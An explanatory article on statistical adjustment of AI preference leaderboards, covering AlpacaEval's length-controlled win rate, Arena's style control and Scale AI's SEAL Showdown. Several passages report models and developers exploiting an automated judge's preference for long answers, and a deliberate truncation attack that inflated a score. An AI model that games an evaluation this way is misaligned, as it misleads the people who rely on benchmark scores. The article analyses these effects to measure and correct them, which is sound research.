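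A nearly empty stratum is also a problem, because it makes the standardized win rate imprecise. If the model had written the shorter answer ten times instead of 100, the standard error of its standardized win rate would be about 5 points. Real evaluations could have a similar problem. In the physicians' comparisons that Feng and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer, so any estimate of how it does with longer answers uses only a small part of the data.

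Positivity also limits how many variables an analyst can stratify on at once. With three groups for length, three for formatting and four for type of prompt, there are 36 strata, and 1,000 comparisons leave an average of 28 in each. Many strata would have no comparisons for at least one model. Hernán and Robins note that positivity matters only for variables that need adjustment, so if eye color isn't one of them, an analyst doesn't have to check that every treatment occurs among people with blue eyes. But leaderboards that adjust for several style features would soon have too few comparisons in each stratum, which is one reason to use a regression. A regression fills in the empty strata by assuming that the effect of length follows a particular curve, and the data can't test that assumption where there are no comparisons.

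A leaderboard can guarantee positivity for pairs of models because it decides which pairs visitors see. The error bars that Chiang and colleagues compute require every pair's probability of selection to stay above a fixed minimum. Sargent and colleagues studied whether a language-model judge could replace part of this sampling by predicting how people would vote. A better judge reduces the random sampling needed, but they proved that some random sampling must continue unless the judge's predictions are perfect. A leaderboard has no such control over response length, which depends on what the models write.

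### Prompt type is fixed in advance, length is not

The arithmetic works for any variable that divides the comparisons into groups, but using it is much easier to justify for some variables than for others. Prompt type is a good candidate. Suppose two models are each compared with the same baseline 1,000 times, and the baseline is easier to beat at writing than at coding.

| Model | Writing prompts | Coding prompts | Raw win rate | Standardized win rate |
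|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 of 200 (70%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 46% | 55% |
| B | 520 of 800 (65%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 59% | 50% |

Model A's win rate is 5 points higher on both writing and coding prompts, but its raw win rate is 13 points lower because it received mostly coding prompts. Standardizing to an equal mix of the two gives A a 5-point lead. Any other mix would give the same lead, since A's advantage is the same on both kinds of prompt.

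This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the combined data show the opposite difference from the one found in every subgroup. According to *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* (Rojanaworarit, 2020), it occurs when confounding characteristics are unequally distributed between the groups. Here the confounder is the type of prompt, which the model's answer can't affect because the user wrote the prompt first.

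This kind of confounding can arise only when models receive different mixes of prompts, which many evaluations prevent by design. AlpacaEval gives every model the same instructions. Arena picks models without regard to the prompt, so their mixes should be similar. Bakshi and colleagues checked whether differences in prompts could explain the lopsided votes between related models. They divided the votes into 24 strata by difficulty, language, whether the prompt involved code, and conversation length, then reweighted the votes between related models to match the prompt mix of votes between unrelated models.

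Reweighting barely changed the results. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models with the same gap in scores, both before and after reweighting. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the ratio fell from 1.26 to 1.25. The risk is greater on sites where users can pick the models themselves, such as Compar:IA.

Even when every model faces the same mix of prompts, the evaluator has to choose which mix to weight by. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) reports that queries in SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of the prompts people submit to Arena. A company that uses models mainly for SQL would learn little from the overall ranking and should weight the strata by its own use instead. The paper proposes a model that predicts a separate leaderboard for each prompt. A user can then average the predictions over their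 own past prompts, which is direct standardization with those prompts as the reference population.

The choice of mix can greatly affect a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding votes on prompts in a language where a model does well could raise it by up to 15 places in Arena data.

Unlike prompt type, response length depends on the model, so it can be a mediator. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the distinction between confounders and mediators to two medical cases of Simpson's paradox. In the first, the size of a patient's kidney stones is a confounder, so the paper recommends using the results for each size group. In the second, the treatment changes the patient's blood pressure, so the paper recommends using the overall result.

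Some studies of preference data analyze the two kinds of variable separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which examines models' answers to clinical cases, divides the data by the length of the case description, a rough proxy for complexity that is fixed before any model answers. Models that people preferred tended to do worse on safety in both short and long cases, so differences in case length are unlikely to explain the pattern. In a separate analysis of answer length, winning answers tended to be longer.

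The counts in the table for models A and B could also describe answer length. Suppose both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, and the labels "writing prompts" and "coding prompts" were changed to "longer than the baseline's answer" and "shorter". A still has the higher win rate at either length, and standardization still puts it ahead, 55% to 50%. But because both models answered the same prompts, the raw win rates are not distorted by one model having had an easier set. People preferred B's answers to the baseline's 59% of the time and A's only 46% of the time, and anyone who switched from A to B would get B's longer answers along with its other traits.

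## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: predicting the vote at equal length

AlpacaEval's designers at first saw no need to adjust for length. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when the answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. But once developers began competing on the leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues found that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

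Dubois and colleagues proposed the length-controlled win rate, which became AlpacaEval's default score in 2024. The leaderboard has only one answer from each model to each instruction, and that answer is rarely the same length as the baseline's, so nobody can directly observe how a model would do at equal length. They instead fit a regression to the judge's verdicts and use it to predict what the verdicts would be at equal length.

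### The regression

The regression predicts the probability that the tested model m beats the baseline b on instruction x:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- model term = θ_m − θ_b
- length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)
- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term is the tested model's advantage when the other two terms are zero.

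In the length term, the length difference is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 0.76 when the length difference is one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so the first few hundred extra characters matter much more than the next few hundred. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the judge's verdicts on this model's answers.

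The formula gives each model a single φ for all instructions, so it assumes extra length helps as much on a request for a short fact as on a request for an essay. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, warns that such an adjustment may not carry over to new prompts. The adjustment may also fail when a system picks the best of many candidate answers to one prompt, because the effect of length can vary between prompts.

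In the instruction term, γ_x measures how easy the baseline is to beat on instruction x. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. The factor ψ_m − ψ_b measures how closely the tested model's results follow this pattern. Dubois and colleagues include instruction difficulty because it explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise. Difficulty is not a mediator, because the tested model does not affect how hard an instruction is.

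All three terms change sign if the tested model and the baseline swap places, and all three are zero if the baseline is compared with itself. The length-controlled win rate therefore keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate.

Dubois and colleagues first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b set to one, to estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions. They then hold those estimates fixed and fit the remaining three coefficients separately for each model, using the judge's verdicts on its answers. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores. Re-estimating the difficulties whenever a model is added would make them more accurate, but the designers didn't think this was worth constantly changing published scores.

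With 120 models, the procedure estimates 1,165 parameters from 96,600 verdicts. That is plenty of data overall, but each model's length coefficient depends on how the lengths of its own 805 answers vary.

### From one prediction to a win rate

A hypothetical model has a model term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8. Its answer to an instruction of average difficulty (γ_x = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's.

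As written: logistic(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) = logistic(0.41) = 60%

At equal length: logistic(−0.2 + 0) = 45%

The judge will probably prefer this answer, but the regression predicts that the judge would probably prefer the baseline's if both were the same length. An answer two standard deviations longer would have a 64% chance of winning, and no amount of extra length could raise that chance above 65%.

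The win rate is an average over instructions of different difficulty. Suppose there are three, with instruction terms of −1, 0 and 1, and the model's answer to each is one standard deviation longer.

| Instruction term | Predicted win probability as written | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36% | 23% |
| 0 | 60% | 45% |
| 1 | 80% | 69% |
| Average | 59% | 46% |

The length-controlled win rate is the average in the last column, 46%. For the real benchmark, the formula is

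length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions x of logistic(model term + instruction term)

This is a form of standardization. Each instruction acts as a stratum with a reference share of 1/805, and a predicted win rate replaces the observed one. Medical statisticians adjust trial results the same way. *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials* describes how to fit a regression, predict every participant's outcome under each treatment, and average the predictions.

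*Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* distinguishes this "marginal" method from a "conditional" one, which sets the other variables to standard values, usually their means, and makes a single prediction for each group. AlpacaEval combines the two by setting the length difference to zero everywhere and averaging over the actual spread of instruction difficulty. In the invented example, this averaging gives 45.7%, while using one instruction of average difficulty would give 45.0%. The results differ because the logistic curve isn't a straight line.

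In an ordinary logistic regression, the average prediction equals the observed rate, as *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* notes. Averaging the predictions with the length term left in would therefore return the raw win rate, and the whole difference between the raw and length-controlled rates would come from setting that term to zero. AlpacaEval fits its regression with penalties, which can disturb this equality, but the equality is still a good guide to what the adjustment does.

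The adjustment doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't correct a judge's choice of a padded answer over a better short one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* points out that the adjustment affects only quantities computed from the overall win rates, such as a model's rank.

### Effects on the leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues gave six models extra instructions to find out how easily a developer could raise a score by changing the length of answers. One instruction asked for "as much detail as possible", and another asked for concise answers that contained all the necessary information. The table shows four of the models, and the swing is the change in score, in percentage points, from the concise prompt to the verbose one. GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so it scores 50% by definition without an extra instruction.

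| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Raw: swing | Adjusted: concise | Adjusted: verbose | Adjusted: swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's swing shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's fell only from 15 points to 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, but shrank relative to the model's average score, which also rose. Dubois and colleagues measure the standard deviation across the three prompts as a share of the average, and report that it fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining movement could reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be brief may leave out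 something useful.

The adjustment also changed the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 2,049 characters, and many proprietary models gave considerably shorter answers. These models moved up, while several open models with long answers moved down. The table gives examples from the leaderboard of 19 March 2024.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained or lost |
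|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |

The adjustment moved the Snorkel model from almost six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to ten points behind it. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. Their developers may not have done this on purpose, because training on human or AI preferences tends to lengthen answers.

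Near the bottom of the table, a small change in win rate can move a model many places. Guanaco-13B fell 12 places because its win rate dropped from 3.5% to 3.0%.

The metric owes its reputation mostly to its agreement with Arena. Length control raised the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models on both leaderboards. That was the highest figure Dubois and colleagues knew of for any automatic benchmark. But the bootstrap p-values were 0.07 for the improvement over raw AlpacaEval and 0.06 for the improvement over MT-Bench. Both are above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive at best.

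The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Strong models have more similar scores, so their order is harder to reproduce than the order of a set that includes very weak models. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena at the time, found a correlation of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.913 for MT-Bench among 20 top models. The same post introduced a competing benchmark, Arena-Hard, which had a correlation of 0.941.

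### Two simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two methods that other people had proposed.

The **length-balanced win rate** uses stratification. It splits a model's answers into those longer and those shorter than the baseline's, computes the win rate in each group, and averages the two. The **length-normalized win rate** divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length, which lowers the rate more for models with longer answers. The designers chose this function because it worked best of the several they tried.

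| Score | Correlation with Arena | Variation across length prompts | Gain from truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The regression beats the length-balanced win rate on all three measures. Its lead over the length-normalized win rate is less clear. If the evidence that 0.98 is better than 0.94 is only suggestive, the evidence that it is better than 0.96 must be weaker still. Normalization is also harder to exploit by truncation. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly on principle. It estimates a controlled direct effect, the effect of swapping models while holding length fixed. It also produces a true win rate, whereas a normalized score doesn't generally turn into its complement when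 the model and the baseline swap places.

### Truncated answers

The last column of the table comes from an attack in which Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, equivalent to 30 certain wins in 805 comparisons. Without a safeguard, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

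The attackers shortened the model's bad answers, so in the doctored data short answers lose and answers of normal length win. The regression reverses cause and effect by attributing the losses to length. Because no bad answers of normal length remain in the data, it predicts that the model would do far better if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

The safeguard is a penalty on the length coefficient, φ. A regression normally chooses the coefficients that best predict the verdicts. The penalty grows with the size of φ, so the regression gives φ a large value only if that improves the predictions a lot. Explaining the losses with a low model term then incurs less penalty than explaining them with a large φ, and the length coefficient accounts for only part of what the model term leaves unexplained. The penalty lowered the score from 25.9% to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on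 models entered without cheating.

A score of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate. The attack wouldn't have raised GPT-4's rank on the leaderboard, because three versions of GPT-4 with intact answers had length-controlled win rates between 30% and 38%, higher than even the unpenalized 25.9%. But a system that gives a useless answer to nearly every instruction shouldn't score anywhere near 26%.

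The length-balanced win rate does much worse. After truncation, nearly every answer longer than the baseline's is a win and nearly every shorter one is a loss. The two groups count equally however few answers they contain, so their average is close to 50%. The gain of 40.8 points in the table corresponds to a score of 44.5%.

### When a model never writes at the baseline's length

The regression can also lack the data it needs when a model isn't trying to game the benchmark. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that AlpacaEval doesn't check for positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no data on how good they would be at the baseline's length, but the software still reports a length-controlled win rate.

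The formula makes it possible to see what happens in such a case. Suppose a model's answers are on average 1,500 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 300. The typical answer is then five standard deviations longer, and tanh is almost exactly 1 for nearly every instruction. The length term is therefore always about φ, and the regression can estimate only the sum of φ and the model term. If that sum is 0.6, these two explanations fit the verdicts equally well:

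- The model term is −0.2 and φ is 0.8. At equal length, the model would win 45% of the time on an instruction of average difficulty.
- The model term is 0.6 and φ is 0. At equal length, it would win 65% of the time.

The penalty on φ favours the second explanation, which credits the model alone rather than length. The penalty is meant to guard against truncation, but it could therefore inflate the score of a consistently verbose model. Dubois and colleagues did not see this effect, perhaps because few models on the leaderboard at the time were so consistently verbose.

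D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that one of their own models benefited from this problem. They trained Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model in 20 ways, one of which taught it to imitate answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. That version's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. Its best improvement on MixEval-Hard, a test whose questions have known answers, was only 2.45 points. Another version gained 7.65 points on that test but only 5.08 on AlpacaEval, with answers 520 characters longer than before training.

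This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The figures of 2.45 and 7.65 come from the June 2024 edition of MixEval-Hard. On the August edition, the imitating model gained 5.05 points, tying for fourth place among the 20, and the other version gained 5.95, so the AlpacaEval result looks less anomalous. Extra length also didn't reliably produce a high score. The model whose answers grew the most, by 12,669 characters, lost 22 points. Without answers near the baseline's length, the prediction could be too high or too low.

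D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say only that positivity may have failed. Even with an average increase of 1,883 characters, a fair number of answers could be near the baseline's length. Leaderboards could easily publish a count of those answers, which would show how much the score depends on extrapolation.

When there are too few such answers, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model to write shorter or longer ones. This would supply the missing data, but it requires the further assumption that an answer written under instructions to be brief is as good as the one the model would otherwise have written at that length.

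Another option is to compare only answers of similar length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* used both this restriction and regression to recheck its AlpacaEval results. Its matched subset contained only prompts on which the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. The two methods disagreed in one comparison, where Anthropic's Haiku was the judge. A model called Flash-Lite did better than its sibling Flash on the matched subset but worse in the regression. Because the methods use different answers, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, but it means the ranking of those two models depends on the method.

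### Matching the lengths beforehand

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that controls for length by changing the baseline answer instead of predicting the vote. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five sets of baseline answers, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with a baseline answer from the same range.

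They tried it on GPT-4 Turbo with three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called "Quality Enhancement", for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People also judged the answers against both AlpacaEval's usual baseline and the matched one. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Prompt | Length-controlled | Judge, matched lengths | People, matched lengths | People, usual baseline |
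|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 10.8 |
| Detailed | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Quality Enhancement | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 66.7 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rate with the last column, find gaps of 7 to 24 points, and conclude that the metric has inherent problems. This comparison is unfair because the people whose votes are in the last column saw answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled win rate is meant to predict the judge's choices when the lengths are equal. If length affects people's votes, one would expect a large gap.

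The judge's verdicts at matched lengths are a better test of the regression. Its predictions differ from them by 6.7, 1.2 and 8.4 points, calculated from the unrounded figures. The regression came close for detailed answers, but it scored concise answers too high and those from the Quality Enhancement prompt too low. It also ranked the detailed prompt above Quality Enhancement, whereas both the judge and the people preferred Quality Enhancement when lengths were matched.

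Even this test isn't exact. Hu and colleagues match the baseline answer's length to the tested answer's, so a concise answer competes with another concise answer. The regression instead predicts how the tested model would do at the baseline's length. The two results could differ because a model could be better than the baseline at writing 100 words and worse at writing 400.

Dubois and colleagues use the baseline's length as the standard for convenience and acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the reader will see the answer. The paper's alternative benchmark makes length part of the task by stating a word limit in each prompt, and an answer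 that exceeds the limit automatically loses. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it nearly half the time.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the latest official AlpacaEval leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. Researchers now use the length-controlled win rate mainly to test whether a new training method improves a model or just makes it wordier.

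Researchers usually report the length-controlled win rate next to the raw one, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does, and one can rise while the other falls. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) tested several ways of training a small model on preferences. Most of them raised the model's raw win rate, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate.

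*AdaDPO* (2026) goes further and treats the gap between the length-controlled and raw win rates as a measure of how much a model exploits length. The paper compares a new training method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard one, in 16 settings. The new method had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 settings and the higher raw win rate in nine. In 14 settings, its length-controlled win rate exceeded its raw win rate by a larger margin than DPO's did. But this margin depends heavily on how long a model's answers are compared with the baseline's, and the new method produced shorter answers than DPO in 12 settings. The larger margins may therefore reflect little more than shorter answers. The higher length-controlled win rates in 13 settings are better evidence that the method improved the answers.

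The adjustment removes only the advantage that the regression attributes to length, so two models with the same model and instruction terms get the same score even if one writes twice as much. Some researchers nevertheless describe it as a penalty for long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses this description to explain why a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored poorly on AlpacaEval, since its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained in another way. But if the regression is right, a low score means that the model would do poorly at equal length too.

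Other papers have also used the method on tasks outside AlpacaEval. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same three-term regression to score answers tailored to individual users. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations, where the adjusted and raw win rates differ by only one or two points. The source text largely determines how long a translation should be, so there is probably little length effect to remove. The paper states that the adjustment needs about 400 items per comparison, and it uses the raw win rate when reporting each direction of translation separately.

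## Style control in public leaderboards

Arena could not use AlpacaEval's regression unchanged because it has no fixed baseline model, and its visitors write their own prompts, so there is no shared set of prompts whose difficulty it could estimate. In August 2024, Li and colleagues kept Arena's Bradley-Terry regression and added the differences in style between the two answers as covariates.

### The regression

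The new formula has one extra term:

P(A wins) = logistic(score A − score B + style term)

style term = γ_length × length + γ_headers × headers + γ_bold × bold phrases + γ_lists × lists

The regression estimates the four coefficients, written γ, from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. It measures length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All four features have the same form:

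feature = (value for A − value for B) / (value for A + value for B)

The software then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation.

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative to the size of the answers. Li and colleagues point out that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but the fraction is 0.02 for the first and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's tanh formula uses the absolute difference, so it treats the two pairs alike.

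The fraction works less well for small counts. As written, it gives one bold phrase against none the same value as 50 against none. It is undefined if neither answer contains bold text, so the software needs an extra rule.

Suppose that A beats B in 60% of votes, and that A's answers are usually longer by one standard deviation. The raw gap between their scores is 0.41, or 70 rating points. Li and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, which is equivalent to 43 points. Subtracting it leaves A about 27 points ahead, so A should win roughly 54% of votes when the answers are equally long.

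Because each model's score already accounts for its usual success, the length coefficient depends mostly on whether models do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual.

### The ranking in 2024

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the original version of the post, gives the coefficients from three regressions.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
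| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. With all four features in the regression, an advantage of one standard deviation in list items corresponded to only about 5 rating points. Without length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. These values describe the voters and models of 2024, and the list coefficients in *RSI Arena* were seven to nine times as large.

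The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

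Claude 3 Opus gained much more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a style feature, but the change in a model's score also depends on how unusual the model's style is. The result would make sense if Claude 3 Opus used far less formatting than other models but wrote answers of fairly normal length.

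The ranks also exaggerate some of the changes. In 2024, models shared a rank when the votes could not distinguish them, and at least five models were tied for sixth before the adjustment. A small loss of points could drop a model below all the others it had tied with. Arena now gives each model a unique rank, along with the range of ranks consistent with the votes.

Li and colleagues began by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise. The adjusted ranking fits that experience better, but this is weak support for the method because the same experience prompted them to look for an adjustment. They describe their analysis as observational and say it cannot rule out unmeasured causes of both length and quality.

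### Tone, search and ongoing conversations

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, April 2025) extended the method to emotional expression by adding the number of emojis and a five-level tone rating, from very negative to very positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rated the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation.

With these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. In the raw votes on Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative.

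Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of these answers came from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wanted harshness. If so, a single coefficient for a very negative tone combines conversations where the tone helped with others where it hurt. Tone ratings are also less reliable than emoji counts because a model has to judge the tone, and when it misjudges, part of tone's effect remains in the scores.

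Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so anyone can check how much the adjustment affects a given model. Style control has been the default for the text leaderboard since May 2025. Arena has released the code that computes the scores.

The default varies between leaderboards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as its default in August 2025. The company had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and wanted to study the difference first. A style coefficient is therefore specific to a setting, and even within the text leaderboard it averages over many kinds of request.

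A further change came in May 2026. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of direct chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Before counting these votes, it found two new biases in them:

- Visitors tended to choose the answer on the left.
- A model had an advantage if it came from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. These adjustments are easier to justify than the one for length, because an answer can't affect its position on the screen or who wrote the earlier messages. The bias from earlier messages could also have distorted the ranking. If visitors chat more with some companies' models, those models would have the advantage more often.

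### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people use a chat application as they normally would and occasionally receive two answers to a message, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival model. The application hides which model wrote each answer.

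Scale AI's regression includes a term for whether a model was the one already in use, much like Arena's later correction for organizations. Its three style features are the differences between the two answers in token count, number of formatting elements, and loading time. As on Arena, the raw effect of length is large. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

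Unlike Arena, Scale AI does not divide the difference between two responses by the sum of their values. Each extra token has the same effect on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning), so a lead of 4,000 tokens counts twice as much as a lead of 2,000. Arena's fraction cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, and AlpacaEval's curve also flattens out. The three methods can therefore make quite different adjustments for pairs with very uneven lengths, even if they agree on typical pairs.

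The table shows the ranks of five models under each adjustment.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the adjustment for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, so it gained from the adjustment for formatting, but the other two adjustments cancelled that gain.

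People preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that unobserved confounders could explain the result. For example, extended thinking may make some answers both better and slower. Scale AI's comparison of Claude models with and without extended thinking gives some support for this explanation, since thinking helped on harder prompts, though such prompts were uncommon. To the extent that this explains the preference, adjusting for loading time removes credit for better answers. Few people want to wait for its own sake, so an analyst who finds a positive coefficient for loading time should suspect that it is a proxy for something else.

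### One coefficient for every model

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena and Scale AI estimate one shared by all models. Regressions on the votes from *MedArena* and Compar:IA also use shared style coefficients.

Sharing one length coefficient across models helps when a model always writes long answers, a case in which AlpacaEval can't separate the effect of length from the model's strength. Arena can estimate the effect of length from votes on other models' answers and apply it to this one. But there are still no votes on short answers from this model, so Arena has to assume that extra length helps every model equally.

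The assumption that length has the same effect for every model can fail if one model uses extra words for useful detail and another for padding. Suppose that models C and D both have a typical length advantage of one standard deviation. This advantage raises C's log-odds of winning by 0.5 and has no effect on D's. A shared coefficient of 0.25 lowers both models' ratings by about 43 points. C should have lost 87 points and D none, so the adjustment leaves C about 43 points too high and D about 43 points too low.

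A length coefficient shared by all models is harder to manipulate than one fitted to a single model's answers. In the truncation attack on AlpacaEval, the attackers' doctored answers produced the length coefficient that raised their score. On Arena, one model among hundreds has little influence on the shared coefficient. A model with very short answers still gets a bonus, but votes on other models largely determine the size of that bonus.

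Adding a new model to AlpacaEval doesn't change the existing scores. Arena estimates all model scores and style coefficients together, so new votes can shift the coefficients and, with them, every model's score.

### When adding a variable stretches the scale

The difference between a model's raw score and its adjusted score does not necessarily measure the number of points due to style. In a logistic regression, adding a variable that affects the outcome can change the other coefficients even without confounding, a property called **noncollapsibility**. The two scores can therefore differ even if style gives no model an advantage on average.

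*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives a small invented example with two groups of patients.

| Patients | Deaths with the intervention | Deaths with the control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 |
| Group B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 |
| Both groups | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5.4 |

Group cannot be a confounder here, because each group has ten patients on the intervention and ten on the control. Yet the intervention multiplies the odds of death by 9 within each group and by only 5.4 when the groups are combined. By contrast, it raises the probability of death by the same 40 percentage points in each group and overall.

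The same thing happens to rating points. Suppose model A scores 1 higher than model B on the log-odds scale, which is 174 rating points. Style adds 2 to A's log-odds of winning in half of the comparisons and subtracts 2 in the other half, so neither model has a style advantage overall.

- When style favours A, it wins with probability logistic(1 + 2) = 95.3%.
- When style favours B, A wins with probability logistic(1 − 2) = 26.9%.
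- Overall, A wins 61.1% of the time.

A regression without style terms estimates the gap from the 61.1% win rate alone, which gives ln(0.611/0.389) = 0.45, or 78 points. Adding style terms raises the estimate to 174 points, although the models and votes are the same.

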